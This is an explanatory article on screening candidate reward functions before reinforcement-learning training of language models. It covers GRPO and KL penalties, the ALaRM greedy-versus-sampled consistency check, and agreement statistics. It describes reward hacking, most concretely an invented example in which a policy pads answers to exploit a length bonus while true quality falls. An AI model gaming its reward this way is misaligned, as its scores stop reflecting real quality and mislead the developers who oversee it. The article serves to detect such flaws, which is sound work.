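# Checking candidate reward functions for consistency before training on them

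## What a candidate reward is and why it is checked before training

Developers use reinforcement learning as part of a modern language model's final training. The model writes answers, a scoring function called the reward gives each answer a number, and an algorithm changes the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward can be a neural network, a few lines of code, another language model with a list of criteria, or a blend of these. A developer usually has several to choose from, and each one still under consideration is a candidate reward.

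The choice of reward is hard to undo, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including outputs that do so by mistake. Screening means checking candidate rewards before training, on outputs that already exist or take little compute to generate.

### How a model trains on a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt. The initial policy is the model before reinforcement learning, usually after it has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples.

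Training then runs in a loop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this loop for rewards that come from human judgements. The developer takes a batch of prompts, the policy generates outputs for them, and the reward scores each output. An algorithm uses the scores to make a small change to the policy's parameters, and the changed policy generates the next batch of outputs. The most common algorithm in the older literature is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

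A close relative, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), weights each answer by how its score compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and they score 10.2, 7.8, 7.4 and 5.0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean (7.6) from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (about 1.84), following the formula in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). This gives the answers weights of +1.41, +0.11, −0.11 and −1.41 in the update. The top answer becomes more probable, the bottom one becomes less probable, and the middle two hardly change. Adding a hundred points to all four scores would not change these weights. The policy learns from the differences between rewards for the same prompt, which is why so much screening compares outputs in pairs.

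Most recipes add a brake. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward for output y to prompt x, π is the current policy and π₀ the initial one. The average of the bracket over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted. If training has made some output 20 times as probable as it used to be, the bracket is about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 that output loses 0.3 points. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the output, while implementations spread the penalty over the tokens.

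The penalty for moving away from the starting policy is there because the reward has errors, and the further the policy moves, the less the reward's training data covers its outputs. Lambert reports that most systems trained on human feedback still used the penalty as of 2026. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work leaves it out, naming the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models. Developers who leave it out rely more on the reward being right.

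### Where the score comes from

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose training recipe became standard, used a learned reward model. People compared pairs of outputs, and a network learned to give the preferred output the higher score. The usual training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring output, so an output that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy on it. The policy's training therefore relied on the network's estimate of human preference for every output that people had not compared.

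A rule or a tool can replace the network when the answer can be checked. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained on a reward that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response put its reasoning between designated tags. Pan and colleagues judge that such rewards need few resources, are easy to audit and are comparatively hard to exploit. But a rule scores only what it tests, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning earns full marks. On a problem that the policy never solves, every attempt earns the same zero.

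For tasks with no checkable answer, developers increasingly use AI judges, which are language models that grade outputs against written criteria. Lambert reproduces ten criteria for a request that a museum curator might make, to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some are close to rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture), while others call for taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity. Judges cost far less than human annotators, but Lambert cites work that found them inconsistent and inclined to rate their own outputs above those of other models.

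Many rewards are weighted combinations of several signals. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Math models on a correct-or-incorrect signal combined with a score from a learned reward model, so two correct solutions could still receive different rewards. Each choice of weights gives a different candidate reward, and poorly chosen weights can make the reward wrong even when every signal is sound. For example, if correctness adds 1 point and the learned score varies over a range of 5, a polished wrong answer can score higher than a clumsy right one.

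### Greedy decoding, pure sampling and temperature

Any check needs outputs to score, and a policy's outputs depend on how we draw text from its probabilities. For example, a policy continuing "The capital of Australia is" might assign probability 0.6 to Canberra, 0.3 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it produces Canberra every time. Pure sampling draws from the full distribution and produces Sydney in three runs out of ten. Temperature changes the distribution before sampling by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most probable tokens, while temperatures above 1 spread it more evenly.

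| Token | Greedy (T → 0) | T = 0.5 | Pure sampling (T = 1) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Sydney | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Melbourne | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

The differences compound over a longer text. If the policy faced these same odds at ten steps in a row, about 65% of pure samples would contain the least likely token at least once, while greedy outputs never would. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of such unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that pure sampling from OpenAI's GPT-2 drifted into incoherence, and attributed this to the long tail of unlikely tokens. Searching for the most probable text instead produced the same phrase over and over.

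Both faults are less severe in current models than they were in GPT-2, but the mechanism remains, and it gives an easy way to produce two different kinds of output from one model. The greedy output is not necessarily the better one, since Lambert notes that current reasoning models need a temperature above zero to get their best evaluation scores.

### How a reward can rank well and train badly

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score on the training reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Writers also call this reward hacking, especially when the policy has found a specific flaw to exploit. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score very well on the reward even on new prompts, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

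An invented example shows how this can pass a reasonable check. True quality runs from 0 to 10, and the candidate reward equals true quality plus 0.02 points per word. The first four rows here are the answers scored earlier with this reward. The rest are copies of answer A with padding, where every 100 words of padding is assumed to lower true quality by half a point.

| Answer | Words | True quality | Candidate reward |
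|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 8 | 10.2 |
| B | 90 | 6 | 7.8 |
| C | 120 | 5 | 7.4 |
| D | 100 | 3 | 5.0 |
| A + 100 words of padding | 210 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| A + 400 words | 510 | 6 | 16.2 |
| A + 1,000 words | 1,110 | 3 | 25.2 |

The candidate reward orders all six pairs of the four ordinary answers correctly, because these answers have similar lengths and so receive similar bonuses. If the initial policy writes A, B, C and D equally often, its average quality is 5.5. Early training on this reward makes A more common, and average quality rises towards 8. After that, the policy can increase its reward only by padding its answers. Each extra 100 words lowers quality by half a point but adds two points of bonus, so the reward keeps rising past 25 while quality falls to 3, below where it began. Experiments on over-optimisation have measured the same pattern of quality rising and then falling.

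Whether the drift penalty can prevent this depends on β. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each output its initial probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the initial policy writes the 1,110-word answer a million times less often than A. The padded answer scores 15 points more, so with β = 1 its odds against A are multiplied by about 3.3 million, and the ideal trained policy writes roughly three padded answers for every A. With β = 2 the factor is only about 1,800, and the policy writes about one padded answer for every 550 copies of A.

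But the stronger penalty also weakens desirable learning. If A and B start out equally likely, A ends up 11 times as likely as B with β = 1 but only about 3 times as likely with β = 2. The penalty discourages good and bad departures alike. Pan and colleagues, who reviewed the experimental work, likewise conclude that the penalty alone does not fully prevent reward hacking.

### Several candidates and one training budget

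Choosing among candidates by training a policy on each and keeping the best can take a lot of compute. According to Lambert, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, and the Allen Institute for AI continued its best run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Testing five candidates with three runs of that length each would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours. Developers do experiment on smaller models, but Lambert still puts the compute for developing a whole post-training recipe at 10 to 100 times that of the final few runs.

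The results would also be hard to interpret. When the Olmo team evaluated the same models repeatedly, scores on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat quality, had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The difference between two models, each evaluated once, then has a standard deviation of about 1.75, so a one-point lead for one reward over another is very weak evidence that it is better. More evaluation reduces this noise, but not the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

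Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models are hard to evaluate. Developers mostly train them because the true reward is unknown, so they cannot measure a reward model against it. They instead judge it by the policy it trains, a process that Casper and colleagues call "inherently expensive and noisy". The result may also depend on the algorithm, network, compute and settings, and nobody had established which of these matter most. Human approval both trains the reward model and grades the resulting policy, so a flaw that misleads people can go undetected in both steps. Casper and colleagues classed the problem as tractable, but three years later Pan and colleagues still describe a reward's effect as hard to separate from the choice of algorithm, the data and the decoding method.

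Researchers who lack a true reward define one for their experiments. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a set-up in which a large reward model replaces human feedback. Experimenters treat this model's scores as the true reward, called the gold reward, so they can see exactly when a policy goes wrong. A developer training a product has no gold reward. Developers usually have at most a reference reward, such as an older reward model that has worked well or a slow, careful AI judge, and this reference may itself be flawed.

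### What a screen can ask

A developer can check four things about a candidate reward without fully training a policy on it: whether it agrees with a reference, whether it is internally consistent, whether the policy can learn from it, and whether the policy can exploit it. Each check targets a different way training can fail, but whether good results predict a good trained model is an empirical question.

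The natural first check is whether the candidate's scores agree with a reference's, since this requires only a set of outputs and both scores for each. It finds candidates that are plainly wrong or have a sign reversed in the code, but it misses errors that the reference shares or that appear only on outputs outside the set.

A candidate reward is self-consistent if its evaluation stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning. Checking this requires no reference. Pan and colleagues point out that minor rewording can shift reward scores substantially, partly because even a slightly altered text may be new to the reward model. A policy trained on such a reward will optimize for phrasing.

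If a reward gives all of the policy's outputs to a prompt the same score, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt, however accurate the scores are, because it learns from the differences between them. Whether the scores differ depends on the policy as well as the reward. A reward for correct proofs may improve a strong model a good deal but do nothing for a weak one whose proofs all fail.

To check for exploitation, the developer searches for bad outputs that score high, either by generating many outputs and reading the top scorers or by altering good outputs to see what raises the score. The other checks can miss what this search finds, as the length reward shows. That reward ranks every ordinary pair correctly, gives a reworded answer of the same length and quality the same score, and spreads the four answers widely enough for the policy to learn. Unless the tester includes padding among the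 harmless changes, the flaw shows up only when someone adds a thousand useless words to answer A and the score more than doubles.

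## Comparing rewards on greedy and sampled outputs, step by step

The simplest agreement check needs two outputs per prompt and no new labels. The initial policy answers each prompt twice, once with greedy decoding and once with pure sampling, and the developer counts how often the candidate and reference rewards rank the two answers differently. *ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this count to decide which extra reward to add to an existing reward model.

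That existing reward, which Lai and colleagues call the holistic reward, gives a whole answer a single score. They distrusted it on long answers because human annotators compare long texts inconsistently, which makes a model trained on their comparisons noisy too. Judging one aspect, such as factual accuracy, is easier. But aspects can conflict, and a developer who adds them all into a weighted sum can no longer tell which one changed the total. Lai and colleagues wanted a single aspect reward that mostly agrees with the holistic reward, a "copilot" for it, and they discarded the rest before training. Here, the holistic reward is the reference and the aspect rewards are the candidates.

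### From two outputs to a choice

The procedure has seven steps:

1. List candidate rewards that suit the task.
2. For each training prompt, generate one greedy output and one purely sampled output from the initial policy.
3. Score both outputs with the holistic reward and with every candidate.
4. Drop the pairs whose two outputs have the same holistic score.
5. For each candidate, compute its inconsistency, the percentage of pairs on which it and the holistic reward prefer different outputs.
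6. For each reward, compute how often the greedy output beats the sampled one, leaving out ties.
7. Keep the candidate with the lowest inconsistency, and check that its greedy win rate is close to the holistic reward's.

An invented example with five prompts shows the arithmetic. The candidate here is the share of an answer's sentences that are factually correct.

| Prompt | Holistic score (greedy / sampled) | Candidate score (greedy / sampled) | Result |
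|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 0.75 / 0.50 | Agree |
| 2 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.60 / 0.80 | Agree |
| 3 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.50 / 1.00 | Disagree |
| 4 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.67 | Dropped |
| 5 | 0.8 / −0.2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | Candidate tied |

Four pairs remain after the drop, and the two rewards rank the outputs differently in one of them, so inconsistency is 25%. The greedy output scores higher than the sampled output in three of four pairs under the holistic reward and in one of three under the candidate.

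The definition in *ALaRM* drops pairs that tie on the holistic reward but does not cover pairs that tie only on the candidate reward, such as prompt 5. Under a literal reading, these pairs are included in the total but never counted as disagreements. A candidate that gave every output the same score would then have an inconsistency of 0%, the best possible result. Leaving prompt 5 out raises the example's inconsistency from 25% to 33%. Anyone repeating the check should decide how to treat these ties beforehand and report how many there were.

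Ties on the reference cause a different problem when the reference only marks final answers right or wrong. If the policy solves every problem 90% of the time, two attempts get different marks in only 18% of pairs, and the check can use only those pairs.

The win rates in step 6 show which outputs the disagreements favour, but they set only a lower bound on how often the two rewards disagree. Without ties, the rewards' greedy win rates can't differ by more than their inconsistency, because each disagreement shifts the gap by one pair. But disagreements in opposite directions cancel, so two rewards that each prefer the greedy output in 60 of 100 pairs could still disagree on as many as 80 of them. If the disagreements split evenly between greedy and sampled outputs, they may just be noise. If the candidate favours the sampled output in nearly all of them, it is probably responding to some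 feature of sampled text.

### The candidates in question answering and translation

Lai and colleagues ran the procedure on two tasks. For both, they used UltraRM-13B, an openly available reward model with 13 billion parameters, as the holistic reward, without training it further.

For question answering they used a dataset called QA-Feedback, in which the model reads passages from Wikipedia and writes a long answer to an ambiguous factual question. It has 3,853 training examples, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The initial policy was T5-large, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Three of the four candidates were small reward models from an earlier project on fine-grained feedback:

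- The relevance model looks for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text in each part of a sentence and classified 69.6% of development examples correctly.
- The factuality model looks for false or unverifiable claims in each sentence, with an accuracy of 77.8%.
- The completeness model scores the whole answer for missing information and ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly.

The fourth candidate was simply the number of tokens in the answer.

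The relevance and factuality models score pieces of an answer, so comparing two answers requires combining those scores. Lai and colleagues used the share of pieces that the model marked correct, which they call the relevance rate and the factuality rate. A sum would have mixed quality with length. In training, the factuality model gives a correct sentence 0.5 and an incorrect one −0.5. An answer with two sentences, both correct, would therefore total 1.0, the same as an answer with six correct sentences out of ten, even though their factuality rates are 100% and 60%.

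Lai and colleagues plot the inconsistencies in a chart and describe factuality's inconsistency as "significantly lower" than the other three. They selected factuality for this reason and because its greedy win rate was closer to the holistic reward's.

The translation task used Spanish–English text from the proceedings of the European Parliament, with 63,000 training examples. The initial policy was mT5-base, another small model, fine-tuned on the same data. Lai and colleagues took their candidate rewards from off-the-shelf software. One tool finds grammar errors, another estimates how likely a text is to be in a given language (language confidence), and a third measures how hard a text is to read. The later training test added output length as a fourth candidate. Lai and colleagues selected the grammar reward, which had the lowest inconsistency.

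They turned grammar errors into a rate too for the comparison. They define this rate as tokens divided by errors, but that must be a slip, since they treat a lower rate as better and report averages of about 1.2%.

Ties between greedy and sampled outputs on a candidate reward could matter a good deal. With a grammar error rate of 1.2% and about 37 tokens per translation, the trained models averaged fewer than 0.5 errors per translation, so more than half of their translations probably had none. If the initial policy's outputs were similar, many pairs would have tied on grammar. The factuality rate is also coarse, since a four-sentence answer can only have five different rates. Both selected candidates therefore produce ties easily, and if Lai and colleagues did not count ties as disagreements, the ties would have lowered both candidates' inconsistency. This may not have changed either choice,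 but the published description does not rule out that it did.

### How the selected reward entered training

Lai and colleagues added the selected aspect reward, which scored factuality or grammar, only when an output was already good overall. They first rescaled the holistic reward to mean zero and standard deviation one over a set of sampled outputs. They then set a threshold that roughly the top 30% of those outputs exceeded, 0.6 for question answering and 0.5 for translation. An output below the threshold received only its holistic score. An output above it received the aspect reward plus its holistic score multiplied by a weight, which they set by trial to 5 for question answering and 3 for translation.

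For this to work, crossing the threshold must never lower the reward. They ensured this by passing each piece's aspect score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A correct sentence then adds about 0.62. However, an incorrect sentence also adds about 0.38, so the trained reward can rank answers differently from the rate that went through the check:

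| Measure | Two sentences, both correct | Ten sentences, six correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality rate (used in the check) | 100% | 60% |
| Sum of raw sentence scores | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum after the sigmoid (used in training) | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The short answer scores higher on the check, but the long one earns more reward in training. The holistic score, which has a weight of 5, and a cap of 200 tokens per answer both limit the push towards longer answers. Still, the policy trained with the combination wrote answers averaging 97.6 tokens, against 87.8 for the policy trained on the holistic reward alone. A policy trained on raw factuality scores alone averaged 116.8, as expected if about three sentences in four are correct, because each extra sentence then adds about 0.25 on average. A screen should therefore score outputs with the exact quantity that training will maximise, added up in the same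 way.

The full method did fairly well. Lai and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo compare the trained policies' answers, showing it each pair in both orders and keeping only the comparisons where it chose the same answer both times. In question answering, the combined reward won 59.1% of these comparisons against the holistic reward alone and 54.0% against a plain weighted sum, but it did no better than factuality alone, winning 49.2%. In translation, it won between 51% and 52.2% against each alternative. But these results test the whole method, including the threshold, and the method could work well even with a badly chosen candidate.

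### Training with each candidate in turn

To test the selection, Lai and colleagues trained policies with each candidate as the aspect reward, using three random seeds per candidate. They compared the policies pairwise, once with the holistic reward as the judge and once with gpt-3.5-turbo. The figures are average win rates (%) against the policies trained with the other three candidates, with the variation over seeds.

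| Task | Candidate | Judged by holistic reward | Judged by gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Factuality (selected) | 51.93 ± 1.66 | 54.74 ± 0.70 |
| | Relevance | 46.89 ± 0.72 | 55.44 ± 1.12 |
| | Completeness | 49.51 ± 0.82 | 44.97 ± 1.52 |
| | Length | 51.67 ± 0.22 | 44.84 ± 1.32 |
| Translation | Grammar (selected) | 51.58 ± 0.64 | 50.61 ± 1.62 |
| | Language confidence | 49.20 ± 0.46 | 48.66 ± 1.26 |
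| | Readability | 49.53 ± 0.42 | 50.59 ± 1.06 |
| | Length | 49.69 ± 0.26 | 50.14 ± 1.75 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that the selected rewards lead under both judges, but this is true of only three of the four comparisons. In question answering, relevance came out slightly ahead under gpt-3.5-turbo and also won the direct comparison with factuality, 51.05% to 48.95%. The margins elsewhere are often tiny. Factuality beats length by 0.26 points under the holistic reward, well within the variation across seeds. Grammar leads readability by 0.02 points under gpt-3.5-turbo, which is less than one comparison in the 3,000 examples they used.

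The results under the holistic reward are also partly circular. The check selects a candidate that agrees with the holistic reward, training then maximises the two together, and the holistic reward is also the measure of the outcome, so it would be surprising if the selected candidate did badly. Even without this circularity, random selection would find the best of four candidates in both tasks one time in 16.

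That leaves the gpt-3.5-turbo results, where the translation candidates are nearly indistinguishable and only question answering shows large differences. In question answering, factuality and relevance won about 55% of comparisons, while completeness and length won about 45%. The check picked from the better half, but a random choice would also have done so half the time, so this is only weak evidence in the check's favour.

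The two judges' rankings also conflicted. Under the holistic reward, length came a close second and relevance last, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo ranked relevance first and length last. Lai and colleagues attribute this to biases and flaws in the holistic reward, such as consistently overlooking or overvaluing certain aspects. They treat this as separate from inconsistency and outside their paper's scope. The policy trained on UltraRM-13B alone wrote the shortest answers of the four methods in the main experiment, so the conflict probably isn't explained just by UltraRM-13B overvaluing long answers.

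The test covers eight training conditions and policies with fewer than a billion parameters. The policies' small size made the test possible. A question-answering run took about two hours on eight GPUs, so four candidates with three seeds each needed about 192 GPU-hours, and the translation runs needed about half that. At this scale, a developer can skip the check and train on every candidate. The check would save a lot of money at the scale of the Olmo team's work, which used 113,000 GPU-hours on one model, but Lai and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it works there.

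### A bias that both rewards share

The flaws that Lai and colleagues set aside matter a great deal for the check, because agreement with a flawed reference can be a bad sign. Suppose that in every pair one output is truly better. Let e_r be the share of pairs on which the reference prefers the worse output, e_c the same share for the candidate, and b the share on which both do. The two rewards disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

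inconsistency = e_r + e_c − 2b

If the two rewards make their errors independently, b equals e_r × e_c, and inconsistency becomes e_r + e_c(1 − 2e_r). As long as the reference is right more than half the time, this rises with the candidate's error rate, so the candidate with the lowest inconsistency is the most accurate. A noisy reference is therefore not a serious problem, given enough pairs. Lai and colleagues had this situation in mind when they described human comparisons as inconsistent.

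If the errors overlap, the ranking can reverse. For example, a reference might be wrong on 25% of pairs, always because it scores a confident but worse answer too high. Candidate A shares this weakness and makes a few errors of its own. Candidate B lacks it but is wrong on some other pairs.

| Candidate | Wrong on | Wrong together with the reference | Inconsistency | Inconsistency if errors were independent |
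|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 35% | 30% |

The check selects A by a wide margin, although A is wrong three times as often. Adding A to the reference in training would strengthen the bias that a second reward should have corrected. More pairs of the same kind would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

No one knows whether this happened in *ALaRM*, because its pairs had no true labels. But some results suggest that the reference was a doubtful standard. In the main question-answering experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo preferred the policy trained on factuality alone to the one trained on the holistic reward alone in 55.9% of comparisons. Under the holistic reward, the second policy won by almost exactly the same margin. gpt-3.5-turbo also ranked the policy trained on relevance first, although the check had rejected relevance. That model is a weak judge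 by current standards, but when the judges conflict like this, a candidate's disagreement with the reference is only weak evidence against it.

Keeping the most consistent candidate is also a problem because a copy of the reference would have the lowest possible inconsistency and add nothing to training. A useful copilot has to disagree with the reference when the reference is wrong. High inconsistency is a good reason to look closely at a candidate before using it, but a difference between 15% and 20% is weak evidence of which of two candidates would help more.

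Reading the disagreements helps to separate these cases. *Targeting Misalignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to a reward and the policy itself. It looks for outputs on which the reward and the initial model strongly disagree, argues that such conflicts often mean that neither has enough knowledge, and directs human feedback there. A developer comparing two rewards can likewise have people judge a sample of the pairs on which they differ. In the invented example, someone who read all 35 of candidate B's disagreements would find B right in 25 of them. Reading candidate A's disagreements would not reveal its problem, because A and the reference agree on all 25 pairs that they both get wrong. Finding those errors requires human labels on some of the agreed pairs too, or a second reference that came from different data.

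### Why greedy against sampled, and when the pairs mislead

A preference between two outputs means little unless they differ in quality. Two random samples from one policy may be about equally good, and then disagreements between the rewards are mostly noise. Comparing a greedy output with a purely sampled one gives a larger contrast for almost no extra effort. Both outputs come from the model the developer is about to train, and in small models the unlikely tokens that pure sampling allows often make the output visibly worse. These pairs also matched how Lai and colleagues used their policies, since they sampled during training and decoded greedily for the final tests.

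If the reference prefers the greedy output in 80% of pairs, a worthless candidate that always favours the greedy output has an inconsistency of only 20%. The raw percentage therefore needs a correction for agreement by chance.

The bigger limitation is that both outputs come from the initial policy, while the reward's worst errors may be in outputs the policy reaches only after training. In the earlier length-bonus example, the initial policy wrote answer A a quarter of the time and its 1,110-word padded version a million times less often. Over 3,853 prompts like that one, the chance that at least one purely sampled output is the padded answer is about one in a thousand. Greedy decoding would never produce it, so the check would pass the length bonus.

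How much this matters depends on how far training changes the policy. The question-answering runs in *ALaRM* used about 30,000 generated answers, so the trained policies may have stayed fairly close to the text the check covered. A run that lasts for weeks can change the policy much more. Repeating the check on outputs from a partly trained policy would test the reward on some of the outputs a longer run might produce. So would using best-of-n sampling, which selects outputs that the reward scores unusually high.

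Greedy decoding can also fail to produce a complete answer. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) generated one greedy answer per problem with two 1.5-billion-parameter math reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1-Distill. On their two datasets, between 26% and 32% of the greedy answers did not finish within the token limit. About a fifth ended in a loop that repeated the same text word for word.

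Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved an average of 53.6% of problems across six benchmarks when Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 from the most probable tokens, but only 38.7% with greedy decoding. The greedy runs also had a lower token limit (12,288 against 32,768), which may explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a single greedy answer from a model is "a poor measure of its quality". For the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math, greedy and sampled averages stayed within 1.7 points of each other, even though the original model had looped about as often. Similar accuracy under the two decoding methods therefore doesn't prove that the greedy outputs are free of loops.

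In an agreement check, a loop turns a comparison of two answers into a test of whether the reward can recognise a loop. Suppose that 22 of 100 greedy outputs are loops, that the reference scores every loop below the sampled answer, and that three candidates differ as follows:

| Candidate | Disagreement on the 78 normal pairs | Disagreement on the 22 loop pairs | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
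| Scores loops low | 40% | 0% | 31% |
| Scores loops low, better on normal pairs | 30% | 0% | 23% |
| Scores loops high because they are long | 40% | 100% | 53% |

The first and third candidates are equally consistent with the reference on normal pairs, but including the loops makes their scores differ by 22 points. Knowing that a candidate rewards loops is useful, but it should be reported separately because a single percentage cannot show where the disagreement came from. Including the loops also shrinks the difference between the first and second candidates from ten points on normal pairs to eight.

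The remedy is to record whether each output ended on its own and to compute inconsistency separately for the pairs in which both did. If too few such pairs remain, it is probably better to compare two samples drawn at the training temperature than a greedy output and a sample. The outputs in each pair will differ less in quality, but they will resemble the ones the reward scores during training.

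### What happened to the check after 2024

A limited search found no replication of the greedy-against-sampled check and no later work that uses it to choose rewards. The copy of the *ALaRM* README (2024) on ecosyste.ms has commands for training and evaluation but none for the selection step, so a developer who wants to repeat that step may have to rebuild it from the paper's description.

Some newer methods deal with conflicting rewards during training. *GD²PO* (2026) describes a shift towards training on several separate rewards, treats conflicts between them as a central difficulty and handles them inside the training algorithm. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lets developers add auxiliary rewards that may be noisy or unstable, without tuning or combining them in advance. The method activates six such rewards in sequence, drops each one when it no longer brings enough improvement,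 and returns the policy to an earlier state if necessary. The order of the six rewards had only a limited effect on the final result. This approach tests a candidate reward directly instead of predicting how it will behave, but it requires running the training and having a trustworthy measure of improvement.

The most similar check is in *LASeR* (2024), a method that picks one reward model at a time from a pool during training and shifts towards those that work. To study why this did better than combining the models, the researchers sampled pairs of outputs from Llama-3-8B, on exam questions and on real user queries, and measured how far the reward models agreed on which output was better. They found conflicting preferences on both sets, and they think these conflicts partly explain why combining the models produced worse training data. Their pairs contain no greedy outputs, which avoids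 some of the trouble with loops. They report agreement as an F1 score, a classification measure, with one reward model's preferences treated as the correct labels, so their figures are not directly comparable with the inconsistency in *ALaRM*.

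## Measuring how far two rewards disagree

Inconsistency and F1 are two of many statistics that measure disagreement between rewards. They can give quite different impressions of the same scores because each ignores something. Which omission matters depends on how the developer plans to use the reward.

### One prompt, five outputs

Suppose the policy has written five outputs to one prompt, and both rewards have scored them. The scores are invented.

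| Output | Reference score | Candidate score | Reference rank | Candidate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| T | 1 | −3 | 5 | 5 |

Five outputs make ten pairs. The two rewards order eight of them the same way and two differently (P against Q, and P against R), so the inconsistency, d, is 20%. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without ties, tau equals 1 − 2d, so it gives the same information as d, on a scale from −1 (a reversed ranking) to 1 (an identical ranking).

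Spearman's correlation uses the differences in rank, which are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n³ − n) gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Because the differences are squared, one output that moves two places counts for more than two outputs that move one place each.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. Subtracting each reward's mean leaves 3, 2, 0, −1, −4 for the reference and 1, 3, 2, 0, −6 for the candidate. Multiplying the two values for each output and adding the products gives 33. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(30 × 50), gives a correlation of 0.85.

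Top-1 agreement measures only whether both rewards put the same output first. It is 0 for this prompt because they rank different outputs first. That seems too low, since Q is nearly as good as P under the reference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) therefore also reports recovery, the gain over a random choice as a share of the gain from a perfect choice. On the reference, a random output here averages 5, Q scores 7 and P scores 8, so recovery is (7 − 5)/(8 − 5), or 67%.

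The least familiar measure is xi, which *A new coefficient of correlation* (Chatterjee, 2019) introduced to detect whether one variable is a function of another, whatever the function's shape. We compute it by sorting the outputs from lowest to highest reference score and listing the candidate's ranks, this time with rank 1 for the lowest score. The order T, S, R, Q, P gives 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. Neighbouring ranks differ by 1, 2, 1 and 2, which total 6, so xi is 1 − 3 × 6/(5² − 1) = 0.25.

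| Measure | Value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 20% | Size of the gaps, and whether errors fall at the top or the bottom |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | The same |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.70 | The same, though large moves count for more |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.85 | The overall scale and level of the scores |
| Top-1 agreement | 0 | Everything below first place, and the cost of a wrong choice |
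| Recovery | 67% | The order of the outputs not chosen |
| Xi | 0.25 | The direction of the relationship |

Two candidates can get the same number of pairs wrong and still differ in recovery. Suppose a second candidate ranks the outputs P, Q, T, R, S. It also gets two pairs wrong, and its inconsistency, tau, Spearman's correlation and xi all match the first candidate's. But it puts the best output first, so its recovery is 100%.

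Pearson's correlation is high (0.85) mostly because both rewards put T far below the rest. Without T, it drops to 0.42, and Kendall's tau drops from 0.60 to 0.33. If T is a looping answer, most of the apparent agreement comes from both rewards scoring the loop low. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to evaluate translation metrics, gives a similar example in which one extreme point raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while tau is 0.82. Pearson's correlation can also be too low, since two rewards with identical rankings have a correlation below 1 if the relationship between their scores is curved.

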